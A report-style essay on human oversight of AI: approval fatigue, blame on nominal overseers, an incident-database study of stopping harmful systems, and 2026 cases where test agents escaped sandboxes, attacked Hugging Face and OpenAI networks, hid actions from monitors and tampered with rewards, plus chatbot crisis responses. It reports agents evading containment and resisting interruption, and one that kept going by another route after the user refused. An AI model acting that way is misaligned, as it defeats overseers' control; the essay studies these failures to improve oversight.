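Reviewers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), several people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Many real cases are harder to judge than a planted command that would wipe a disk.

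### Who takes the blame

Lawmakers often require a human to oversee government algorithms. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials be allowed to depart from its advice, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it.

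He would require the agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. This seems right, and the bail study shows that agencies can get such evidence. The study also shows that a single verdict on "human oversight" is too crude, because under the same policy one judge in ten made good overrides and the rest made bad ones.

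A nominal overseer who fails may take the blame for a system she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. The overseer absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to brake. She was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked if she had been watching the road, but people are known to be bad at the task Uber gave her, which was to spend hours watching a car that usually drives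 itself.

Approval prompts in software can shift blame in the same way, though much less dramatically. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the log will record that a programmer approved the command, but not that it was her eightieth prompt of the afternoon.

Fear of blame also affects whether people override. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that if the defendant offends again, a judge who followed the recommendation will be blamed less than one who departed from it.

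More public scrutiny doesn't seem to help people use overrides better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

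### Changes that have evidence behind them

**Fewer requests.** Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose computers warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. One hospital sorted the warnings by severity and the other showed them all alike. Doctors heeded 29 per cent of the moderately severe warnings at the first and 10 per cent at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Claude Code's users likewise reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes and only 3 per cent of single commands, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with.)

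Reducing the number of prompts won't do enough by itself. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a session, and one of them, at a random point, is dangerous. If the user refuses dangerous commands at a rate of 17 per cent for the first fifty prompts and 5 per cent after that, her chance of catching it is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

Suppose a classifier shows the user only the twenty most suspicious commands and misses 17 per cent of dangerous ones, as an early version of Anthropic's did on 52 real cases. The user is less tired, but if they catch 17 per cent of the dangerous commands they see, the chance of catching a given one is still only 0.83 × 17% ≈ 14%. If the classifier blocks the command instead of showing it to the user, the chance is 83 per cent.

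Anthropic's auto mode stops suspicious actions automatically before it involves a person. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user. The early version wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff, and the agent usually only had to retry.

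How people respond once they are called in is untested. If every block went to someone who released 40 per cent of the dangerous actions, as participants did in the overreach experiment, protection would fall from 83 to about 50 per cent. Sending the agent to find another route avoids this, but can leave people unsure whether it still respects the limit. This happened to an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who refused several requests and then watched the agent carry on by another approach. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they do so rarely enough to stay alert.

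Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts about unstable approaches could be the most effective single improvement for pilots. They base this on the surveys and had not tested it.

**Drills.** In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave searchers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and the computer told them about their mistakes. The searchers then missed fewer rare targets. Much of the benefit came from a greater readiness to report a target, so such drills probably also cause more false alarms. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) let engineering students experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training. These students checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail, though this didn't remove the risk completely. An employer could similarly plant harmless test commands among an agent's real ones and tell people immediately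 when they approve one.

**Matching authority to skill** has strong support in principle but is hard to do. The city in the bail study would see less misconduct if only the best tenth of its judges could override the algorithm. But to identify those judges, it would have to analyze their results over many cases with a statistical method that few courts could run. It couldn't use years of experience instead. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to concentrate on the facts that the best ones use, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

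In the overreach experiment, users who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each step. This result comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom were in the rule-writing group, so the true difference could be as small as 10 points or as large as 40. Writing rules in advance lets users decide once, without being rushed, but a person who can't anticipate what an agent might do will write a rule that allows it.

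## Whether AI systems get stopped, and whether the stops hold

Someone who notices that an AI system is doing harm may have no way to stop it, unlike in the experiments on approval prompts, where somebody could always refuse. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, to find out how often anyone stops a system that is doing harm.

### How often a harmful system gets stopped

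Perez had two language models from different developers classify 1,400 incidents using written rules he had fixed beforehand. Neither model had access to the other's answers. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80 per cent), the AI system was not stopped.

In 76 of the 241 stops, a company withdrew its own system, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and infrastructure providers cut off another 34 systems. Cut-offs built into the system account for only 32, but the database may miss those that work before anyone gets hurt, so this count may be too low.

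Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its test programme in 2018, after one of its cars had killed Elaine Herzberg. Both decisions came too late for the victim but protected other people, so it is hard to see why only one qualifies. Counting every such withdrawal would lower the 80 per cent figure, but reversing the decisions on cases where the two models disagreed would raise it to about 86.

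He also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of them, somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, nobody could stop the system, but a means of doing so could have been created. For 506 of these, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. For the remaining 126, engineers would first have had to build the technology. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but American courts kept using it, and no institution had the job of suspending it.

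Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. This offers limited reassurance, because he counts a stop as possible even if nobody had invented it yet.

The pattern changes with the system's autonomy. (The counts of stopped systems and unused stops follow from his percentages and totals by arithmetic.)

| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
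|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that is not an agent | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Agents were stopped most often. Among incidents with the same type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agents as for ordinary tools. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

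When a system could not be stopped, the usual reason was missing authority for ordinary tools and missing technology for agents. Missing technology was also more common in incidents involving physical harm (51 cases, against 13 of missing authority). Perez concludes that the law should ensure that agents can be stopped. The table also shows, however, that in 47 of the 82 incidents where an agent was not stopped, a stop was available and nobody used it. A law requiring better switches would not have helped in those 47.

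Hardly any of these agents resemble the shop's refund agent either. Of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software. Of the 51 physical-harm cases in which the technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots, and the harm in those 18 was mostly self-harm or the result of bad medical advice.

### Doubts about the count

The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck. Because most incidents fall into the "no stop" category, two coders who guessed in the same proportions would have agreed on the first question about 63 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

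κ = (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46

For feasibility, the kappa between the models was 0.32. Perez points out that kappa looks low when one category dominates, which is a fair point about the first question. The result for feasibility is more worrying, because every figure about missing authority or technology depends on it, and Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on which of the two was missing. The models also agreed less on how autonomous a system was. Perez settled disagreements about agents and physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 hard or important cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

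One coding rule favours Perez's main legal finding. If someone spread a deepfake or other AI-made content through an online platform, he coded the gap as legal because he thought the victim mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. But he also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen out such content, so another coder could call the gap technical. Recoding 190 of the 506 legal cases as technical would make the two groups equal, and 236 of the 506 are informational harms, the category that includes much of this content. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this rule.

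The database is also a poor sample of AI use. It relies on reports, which favour public harms such as deepfakes, and half its incidents date from 2024 or later. It probably understates how often stops happen, because a stop that quietly prevented harm will usually be missing. But some incidents are included only because somebody stopped a system, such as California's 2021 suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, and these make stops look more common. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies only to recorded incidents, and nobody knows the rate for AI systems in general.

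Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but these tests can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the situations are contrived and the models often suspect they are being tested. Perez found only two incidents in the database of a system resisting interruption. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political subject into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The low count is weak reassurance, because a more capable system might hide its resistance.

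### The stops of 2026

The companies' 2026 accounts are much more detailed than most database entries and show how particular stops worked. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| What stopped | Who noticed | Who could act | How long it took | What permitted a restart |
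|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software service that OpenAI's agents had compromised | OpenAI's monitoring, after an outage on 4 July | OpenAI's security staff | Offline on 5 July; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Staff had closed the known flaw and removed exposed passwords and keys |
| The intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents | Hugging Face, on its own servers | The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July | Nothing to restart |
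| OpenAI's cyber test and the models behind the intrusion | OpenAI's monitoring, on 19 July | OpenAI | Test runs stopped from 19 July; last model copy found on 29 July | Separate approval for each use, with tighter limits and monitoring |
| Outside companies' cyber tests of unreleased Claude models | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, which supplies the models | Resumed by 31 August | New safety practices for the testers |
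| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI | 11 days | Staff had fixed the weaknesses that test agents found |

Hugging Face had the easiest decision because it could see the damage on its own servers, could protect them without anyone's permission, and didn't have to know who the intruder was or what they wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Since he reached that conclusion only afterwards, a trigger based on intent would have been useless to him during the attack.

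But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that between 13 and 19 July, the agents attacked OpenAI's research network and gained full control of one cluster of computers. OpenAI linked this attack to the one on Hugging Face only when it found that its agents had held some of the stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

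OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents using their improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand the significance of the message board. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired the service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Repairing the service was a reasonable condition for restarting it, but nobody had changed the agents' behaviour, which had caused the damage.

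OpenAI has since promised to define who may pause or end such activity and who may approve restarting it. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert. Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to look at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the tests continue and the containment that began on 19 July.

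Nobody was watching closely enough when Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during tests run by another company. Someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment's settings, and for most tests it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It later acknowledged that its checks before release had missed misalignment "of this severity".

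The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. Before restarting the internal tests, it installed a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now cut off internet access by default, check this before every test, and state what the model may access. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for another way to finish it. These are good conditions for a restart because someone can check most of them.

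Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which it trains models by rewarding success. Most had resumed by 31 August. Some remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a better classifier was ready. This was Anthropic's second such halt of the year. In April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and restored those only after repairing them.

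Some evidence suggests that such repairs matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, while the company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The incidents still happened, though, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

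OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this in mid-August. OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Some other work stayed paused until staff could move it to safer computers, with priority given to safety research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

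The August work didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. This time, before restarting training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environments. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

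That is a far better test than the one in July, but OpenAI set the pass mark and graded the result. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

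Withholding a model from release protects customers, but the company can still run it internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the break-in at Hugging Face.

Companies made all of these decisions themselves, unlike the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which followed a government order. They also chose what to publish. If a developer saw a warning, carried on and had no accident, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so the published cases can't show how often companies stop when they should.

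### Why a stop may not hold

**Copies.** By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack and locking away the weights. Six days later they found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. Although the company owned the models and controlled the environment they ran in, it took ten days from the first alert to find the last version.

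The developer of an open-weight model usually can't find the copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, and other people uploaded replacements. A developer can stop offering a model and ask users to delete it, but has no technical way to make them do so. A regulator who orders a recall has the same problem.

The largest models need expensive specialised chips, which most people rent, so a data centre could cut off some copies of a large model if it knew what its customers were running. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer, where a data centre cannot cut them off. Once the developer publishes a smaller model's weights, it can no longer prevent their use, so any testing has to happen before publication.

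**Tasks already launched.** An agent may have started other agents or set up work that continues after it stops, as the purchasing agent did with its scheduled orders. Somebody has to list the open tasks and cancel each one, and the agent's own list may be incomplete. OpenAI had a similar problem with its test runs and is now developing tools to find and halt them across the company by agent or type of test.

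OpenAI's agents in the July incident stored files in an account at another company and ran programs on a third company's computers. OpenAI could stop its models, but it could not close other people's accounts or replace their passwords. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though some of this activity was not part of the July incident.

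A stop that needs many companies is fragile even if each is competent. Suppose ten companies must each close an account, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in time (an invented figure). If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

In practice the chances aren't independent, and one missed account may not matter much. But the calculation shows why someone should check every part of a stop that involves several companies.

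**Effects that outlast the system.** During the break-in, the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private data into a public dataset. Stopping the agents did not make any of that private again. The agents also left material on OpenAI's network, and on 19 July agents running a different model found it and regained administrator access. OpenAI had to remove accounts the models had created and rebuild a whole cluster of computers. Stopping only the model that began the attack would have left the material there for other models to find.

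The same is true of many of the deepfakes in Perez's study. Switching off the image generator does nothing about a picture that thousands of people have already saved, so the victim needs a way to get the picture taken down.

Physical damage can last longer still. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts so much of it to its own computing that the desalination plants shut down. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants. They take days to recover, and until then the people who depend on them have no other source of drinking water. In early September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. An agent that caused the same failure would leave the population just as short of water.

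Perez therefore wants essential services to keep fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For a water company, that means stored water and staff who can run the plant by hand. The top tier of the refrigerator manufacturer's ladder, where buyers take over the ordering, implicitly has the same requirement. Buyers may no longer know whom to call if the agent has placed every order for a few years.

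## What protective interventions do to the people interrupted

When a chatbot breaks off a conversation at two in the morning, the user may have nobody else to talk to, whereas OpenAI loses some computing time when it halts a test of its own agents. People who want companies to step in assume that interrupting a conversation usually helps the user, while those who would leave the decision to the user suspect that it often doesn't. Research could resolve part of this dispute, but most studies so far measure what the chatbot writes and not what the user does next.

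### After the user refuses help

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help each time the chatbot suggested it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots suggested outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply, but differed widely after the first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals.

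The chatbots that repeated the referral most did not always check on the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about her safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies after the change of subject, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which repeated the referral nearly as often, asked in 90.7 per cent. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Only 2 per cent of the replies that urged her to seek help asked what was keeping her from doing so, although people who train volunteers in suicide prevention consider that question central to persuading anyone.

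Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer version dropped the referral earlier. The effect of these replies on real people remains untested, so they don't conclude that the most persistent chatbot is the best. A user who sees the same telephone number for the tenth time might finally call it or might learn not to mention suicide again.

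Some evidence suggests that a referral alone does little. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide called it. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour.

The danger was also plain in the script, and the models were tested without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. Companion products can do much worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) publishes conversations in which companion characters never offered a crisis resource to a simulated user who was planning suicide. These excerpts illustrate typical failures but don't show how often they happen.

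Delusions are harder for a chatbot to handle, because the user may not ask for help or mention any danger. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on scripted conversations in which a delusion gradually developed. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

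According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), Qiu and colleagues tried to measure the effect on users in a simulation. They gave virtual users standard questionnaires for depression, delusions and psychosis, and found that 34.4 per cent of conversations with popular character chatbots led to deterioration. Adding a safety system reduced that share significantly, but nobody knows how closely virtual users' scores follow those of a person in distress.

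Clinicians' criteria for a good reply in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) include naming the danger directly, showing empathy, giving a specific source of help and inviting the person to keep talking. A pause of the kind California's PAUSE Act proposed can meet the first three, but it prevents the person from continuing the conversation until a moderator arrives.

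### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most detailed figures published by a provider, all self-reported. Clinicians working with the company compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The newer model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, and 39 per cent fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

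These results support switching a distressed user from GPT-4o to the newer model, since its replies should be better by the clinicians' standards. They don't measure how she reacts when the replies start to sound different. The clinicians also agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies. OpenAI estimates that failures in real conversations about suicide fell by 65 per cent, but it doesn't give the original failure rate, so readers can't tell how many users still get a bad answer.

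OpenAI's evidence on break reminders is weaker. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports the company's claim that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. The claim has no comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder. Suppose one conversation in ten ended each minute without any prompting (an invented figure). Then

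1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

would end within five minutes anyway, and the reminder would deserve credit for only a few percentage points.

Alerts to parents may often fail to arrive. For *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. None of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished too soon, but the testers say some accounts had been linked for long enough. The institute gets part of its funding from AI companies, including some whose products it tests.

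The institute also ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought necessary. Its record in the scripted conversations was perfect, but the script always mentioned suicidal thoughts or a wish to be dead, while the institute's prompts covered several mental health conditions.

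The trusted contact feature works only if people know about it. An NPR reporter (2026) found that neither she nor several other users had seen it mentioned. When a colleague asked the voice version of ChatGPT about it, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. In focus groups, people with experience of suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman warns that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which might keep them from naming anyone. She wants to see research before she accepts that the feature saves lives.

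### When a familiar chatbot changes

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, studied that reaction and then ran experiments. In one, some users of AI companions faced a version that had turned cold, and some of them could go back to the original. This option reduced the sense that the companion's identity had changed, but people who had the option still scored 39 on a measure of mourning, compared with 16 for those whose companion stayed the same.

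The experiment is better evidence than complaints after an update because it can show that the change caused the reaction. But it involves a friendly companion turning cold, a much bigger change than a more careful reply to one message. It also measures immediate reactions, and some people may recover within days.

The studies of people who lost GPT-4o can't show how common or lasting the distress was. Lai quotes users who wrote of grief and trauma, including one who wished for "a chance to say goodbye", but these users had chosen to join a protest. Someone who missed the model only briefly, or felt better without it, had little reason to post under the same hashtag. Wu also collected only posts that were still public. Neither study measured anyone's wellbeing before and after the loss. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, as of March 2026 no known published study had measured the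 claims behind the protest, such as the complaint that newer models were cold.

Wu cites earlier research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate AI, which some users saw as a technical deletion and others as a death. A rule based on the average user would be too cautious for the first group and too harsh for the second. Grief is a reason to give notice and to offer a way back where the danger allows it. It doesn't prove that a company was wrong to withdraw a model, since people also mourn relationships that were bad for them.

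### What crisis lines can and can't tell us

Chatbots recommend crisis lines more often than any other human service. Americans can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis line, which received 16.3 million contacts between July 2022 and December 2024, according to *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*. *A Qualitative Investigation of Preparedness for the Launch of 988* summarises research in which such lines reduced callers' distress and suicidal feelings, and many callers followed up on referrals. A chatbot that persuades someone to call therefore probably helps that person.

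In an emergency, a counsellor on the 988 crisis line can send help to a caller who hasn't agreed to it. The line's contact totals don't show how often this happens or how those callers fare afterwards. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* notes that the line's public statistics give limited insight into people's experiences of it. The number of calls is therefore not enough evidence to support using 988 as a model for sending rescuers to chatbot users.

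The risk in sending help depends partly on who comes. When Americans call 911 about a mental health crisis, the police often respond, and *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the possible results. *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events*, a small Canadian study, describes 28 mental health emergencies on the National Overdose Response Service, a phone line that stays connected with people while they use drugs. The service sent first responders to eight of these emergencies. Four other callers refused an ambulance, and staff helped them by phone instead. One man had mistaken a panic attack for an overdose, and the operator talked to him until he felt safe. Four callers are far too few to show that talking is as safe as sending an ambulance, but their cases show that people who refuse an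 ambulance can still be helped.

Much of this doesn't apply to a chatbot company. The caller has chosen to phone, and a trained person can ask her what she means and listen to how she answers. She is also much more likely to be in danger than a random chatbot user. If one caller in ten were planning suicide (an invented figure), and a detector caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, about 91 per cent of its alerts would be correct. If the same detector were used on ChatGPT's users, most of its alerts would be wrong, because a much smaller share of them are planning suicide.

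Capacity is another difference. In 2024 the 988 line received about 155,000 contacts a week. If 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, that is 1.5 million people worldwide. If one in six of them were American (another invented figure) and all of those Americans called 988 at ChatGPT's suggestion, the line's weekly contacts would more than double.

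### Enforced breaks in gambling

Gambling companies have tested interruptions on real customers, so their evidence is useful for break reminders. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* describes an experiment at Norsk Tipping, a Norwegian operator that already imposed a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. Earlier research had not settled whether a break calms players or makes them gamble faster afterwards. For one month, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly assigned everyone who triggered a break to one of seven groups. Six groups had breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or fifteen minutes, with or without a message about recent wins and losses. The seventh kept the existing arrangement.

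Players who had the fifteen-minute break stayed away disproportionately longer afterwards than those who had the shorter ones. That suggests a very short interruption may be too weak to change what people do. But since the seventh group also had a 90-second break, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* adds that most players were already used to the breaks and that all of them gambled with a single operator.

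Researchers have studied on-screen messages much more than breaks. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* counts 53 studies of tools built into the games, 41 of them on pop-ups. Many early studies were small and took place in laboratories, as *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* points out. In experiments, messages that ask players to think about their own behaviour ("Do you need to think about a break?") have had more effect than plain information. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* compared the two kinds on a real gambling site. Few players stopped after seeing either: 0.67 per cent of those shown the plain message, and 1.39 per cent of those shown one that also invited them to reflect.

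A chatbot company could copy these methods for users who talk for hours, though a gentle reminder would probably have a small effect. The results are much less useful for understanding a crisis. A break usually helps a gambler by saving her money, even if she is bored, but a suicidal user may gain nothing from having to stop talking. The gambling studies also track how long people stay away, which would be a poor measure of success for someone who had just asked for help.

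### What a false alarm costs

The right response to an alert depends on how often alerts are wrong and what the response does to the people they wrongly identify. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no newer estimate. At that rate, the detector described above would be right in about 12 per cent of its alerts. For possible psychosis or mania, which OpenAI put at 0.07 per cent of users, it would be right in about 6 per cent.

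The company can make the detector stricter, but then it misses more people. The table shows the trade-off for a million users, of whom 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning. The detection rates are invented.

| Detector | Correct alerts | People missed | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
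| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 600 | 900 | 100 | 86% |

Even the strictest of these would produce about 100,000 wrong alerts a week among a billion users.

A correct alert also means only that someone's messages showed signs of planning suicide. Suppose one in fifty of the people correctly flagged would attempt suicide that week without intervention (this figure is invented, like the others here). Then 27 of the 11,335 people the first detector flags would make an attempt without intervention, or about one in 420.

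If the company shows all of them a kind message with a crisis line, and the message prevents one attempt in twenty, it prevents one or two attempts. About 11,300 other people see a message they can ignore. Showing it seems well worth doing, even if the true effect is only a tenth as large. The message does some harm if it appears so often that people stop reading it, or if it makes them feel watched.

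Suppose the company sends the police to all 11,335 people, and one visit in 200 ends in an injury or an arrest. About 57 people would be hurt or arrested, and the visits could prevent at most 27 attempts. An attempted suicide is usually worse than an arrest, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but sending the police on this evidence would be reckless. Before doing so, a company would need much stronger evidence that a particular person was in immediate danger, such as a stated plan and time that a trained reviewer had read in context.

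Locking the accounts would hurt fewer people than sending the police, but nearly 10,000 people per million would lose a service for no reason, and the lock alone would do little for the 1,350 the detector correctly flagged. A lock could help if the chatbot was encouraging an attempt, but switching to a safer model would remove the same danger without leaving the user alone.

### A trial that could settle it

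To find out which intervention helps, a company could randomly assign users whose messages show signs of suicidal planning to different responses. One group might get a crisis line and continue the conversation, a second might get the same but be switched to a more careful model, and a third might have the conversation paused until a person takes over. Researchers would compare suicide attempts and deaths over the following months. They should also ask whether users contacted anyone and whether they still told the chatbot how they felt, because an intervention that led users to hide their thoughts would produce fewer alerts and could look like a success.

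False alarms make such a trial much larger. If one in fifty of the people at risk would attempt suicide and one response reduced that by a fifth, a trial that enrolled only people at risk would need about 17,000 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial that enrolled everyone the first detector flags would need about 148,000 in each group, because most of them were never in danger. ChatGPT has enough users to find that many within days. Following them up would be much harder, because the company doesn't know who later went to hospital. Linking chats about suicide to medical records would also seriously intrude on people's privacy.

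Consent is the hardest ethical problem. A person in crisis can't weigh a research consent form, and asking her to read one is an interruption. Researchers could ask users while they are well, as hospitals do with advance directives, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Teenagers would usually need a parent's permission, which excludes some of those in most danger. It would also be unethical to leave a control group without help. The trial would have to compare responses that experts consider about equally promising, and an independent board would need the power to end it if one group did worse.

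Some useful trials would be much easier to run. A company that is going to retire a model anyway could choose each user's final day at random within a period of several months, and ask volunteers about their mood, sleep and loneliness before and after that day. A break reminder could appear in only half of long conversations. OpenAI introduced its teenage version gradually, so some teenagers had it before others. If the company had chosen the order at random and let outside researchers compare the two groups, it would have learned something about whether the protections worked, without withholding them from anyone for longer than it already did.
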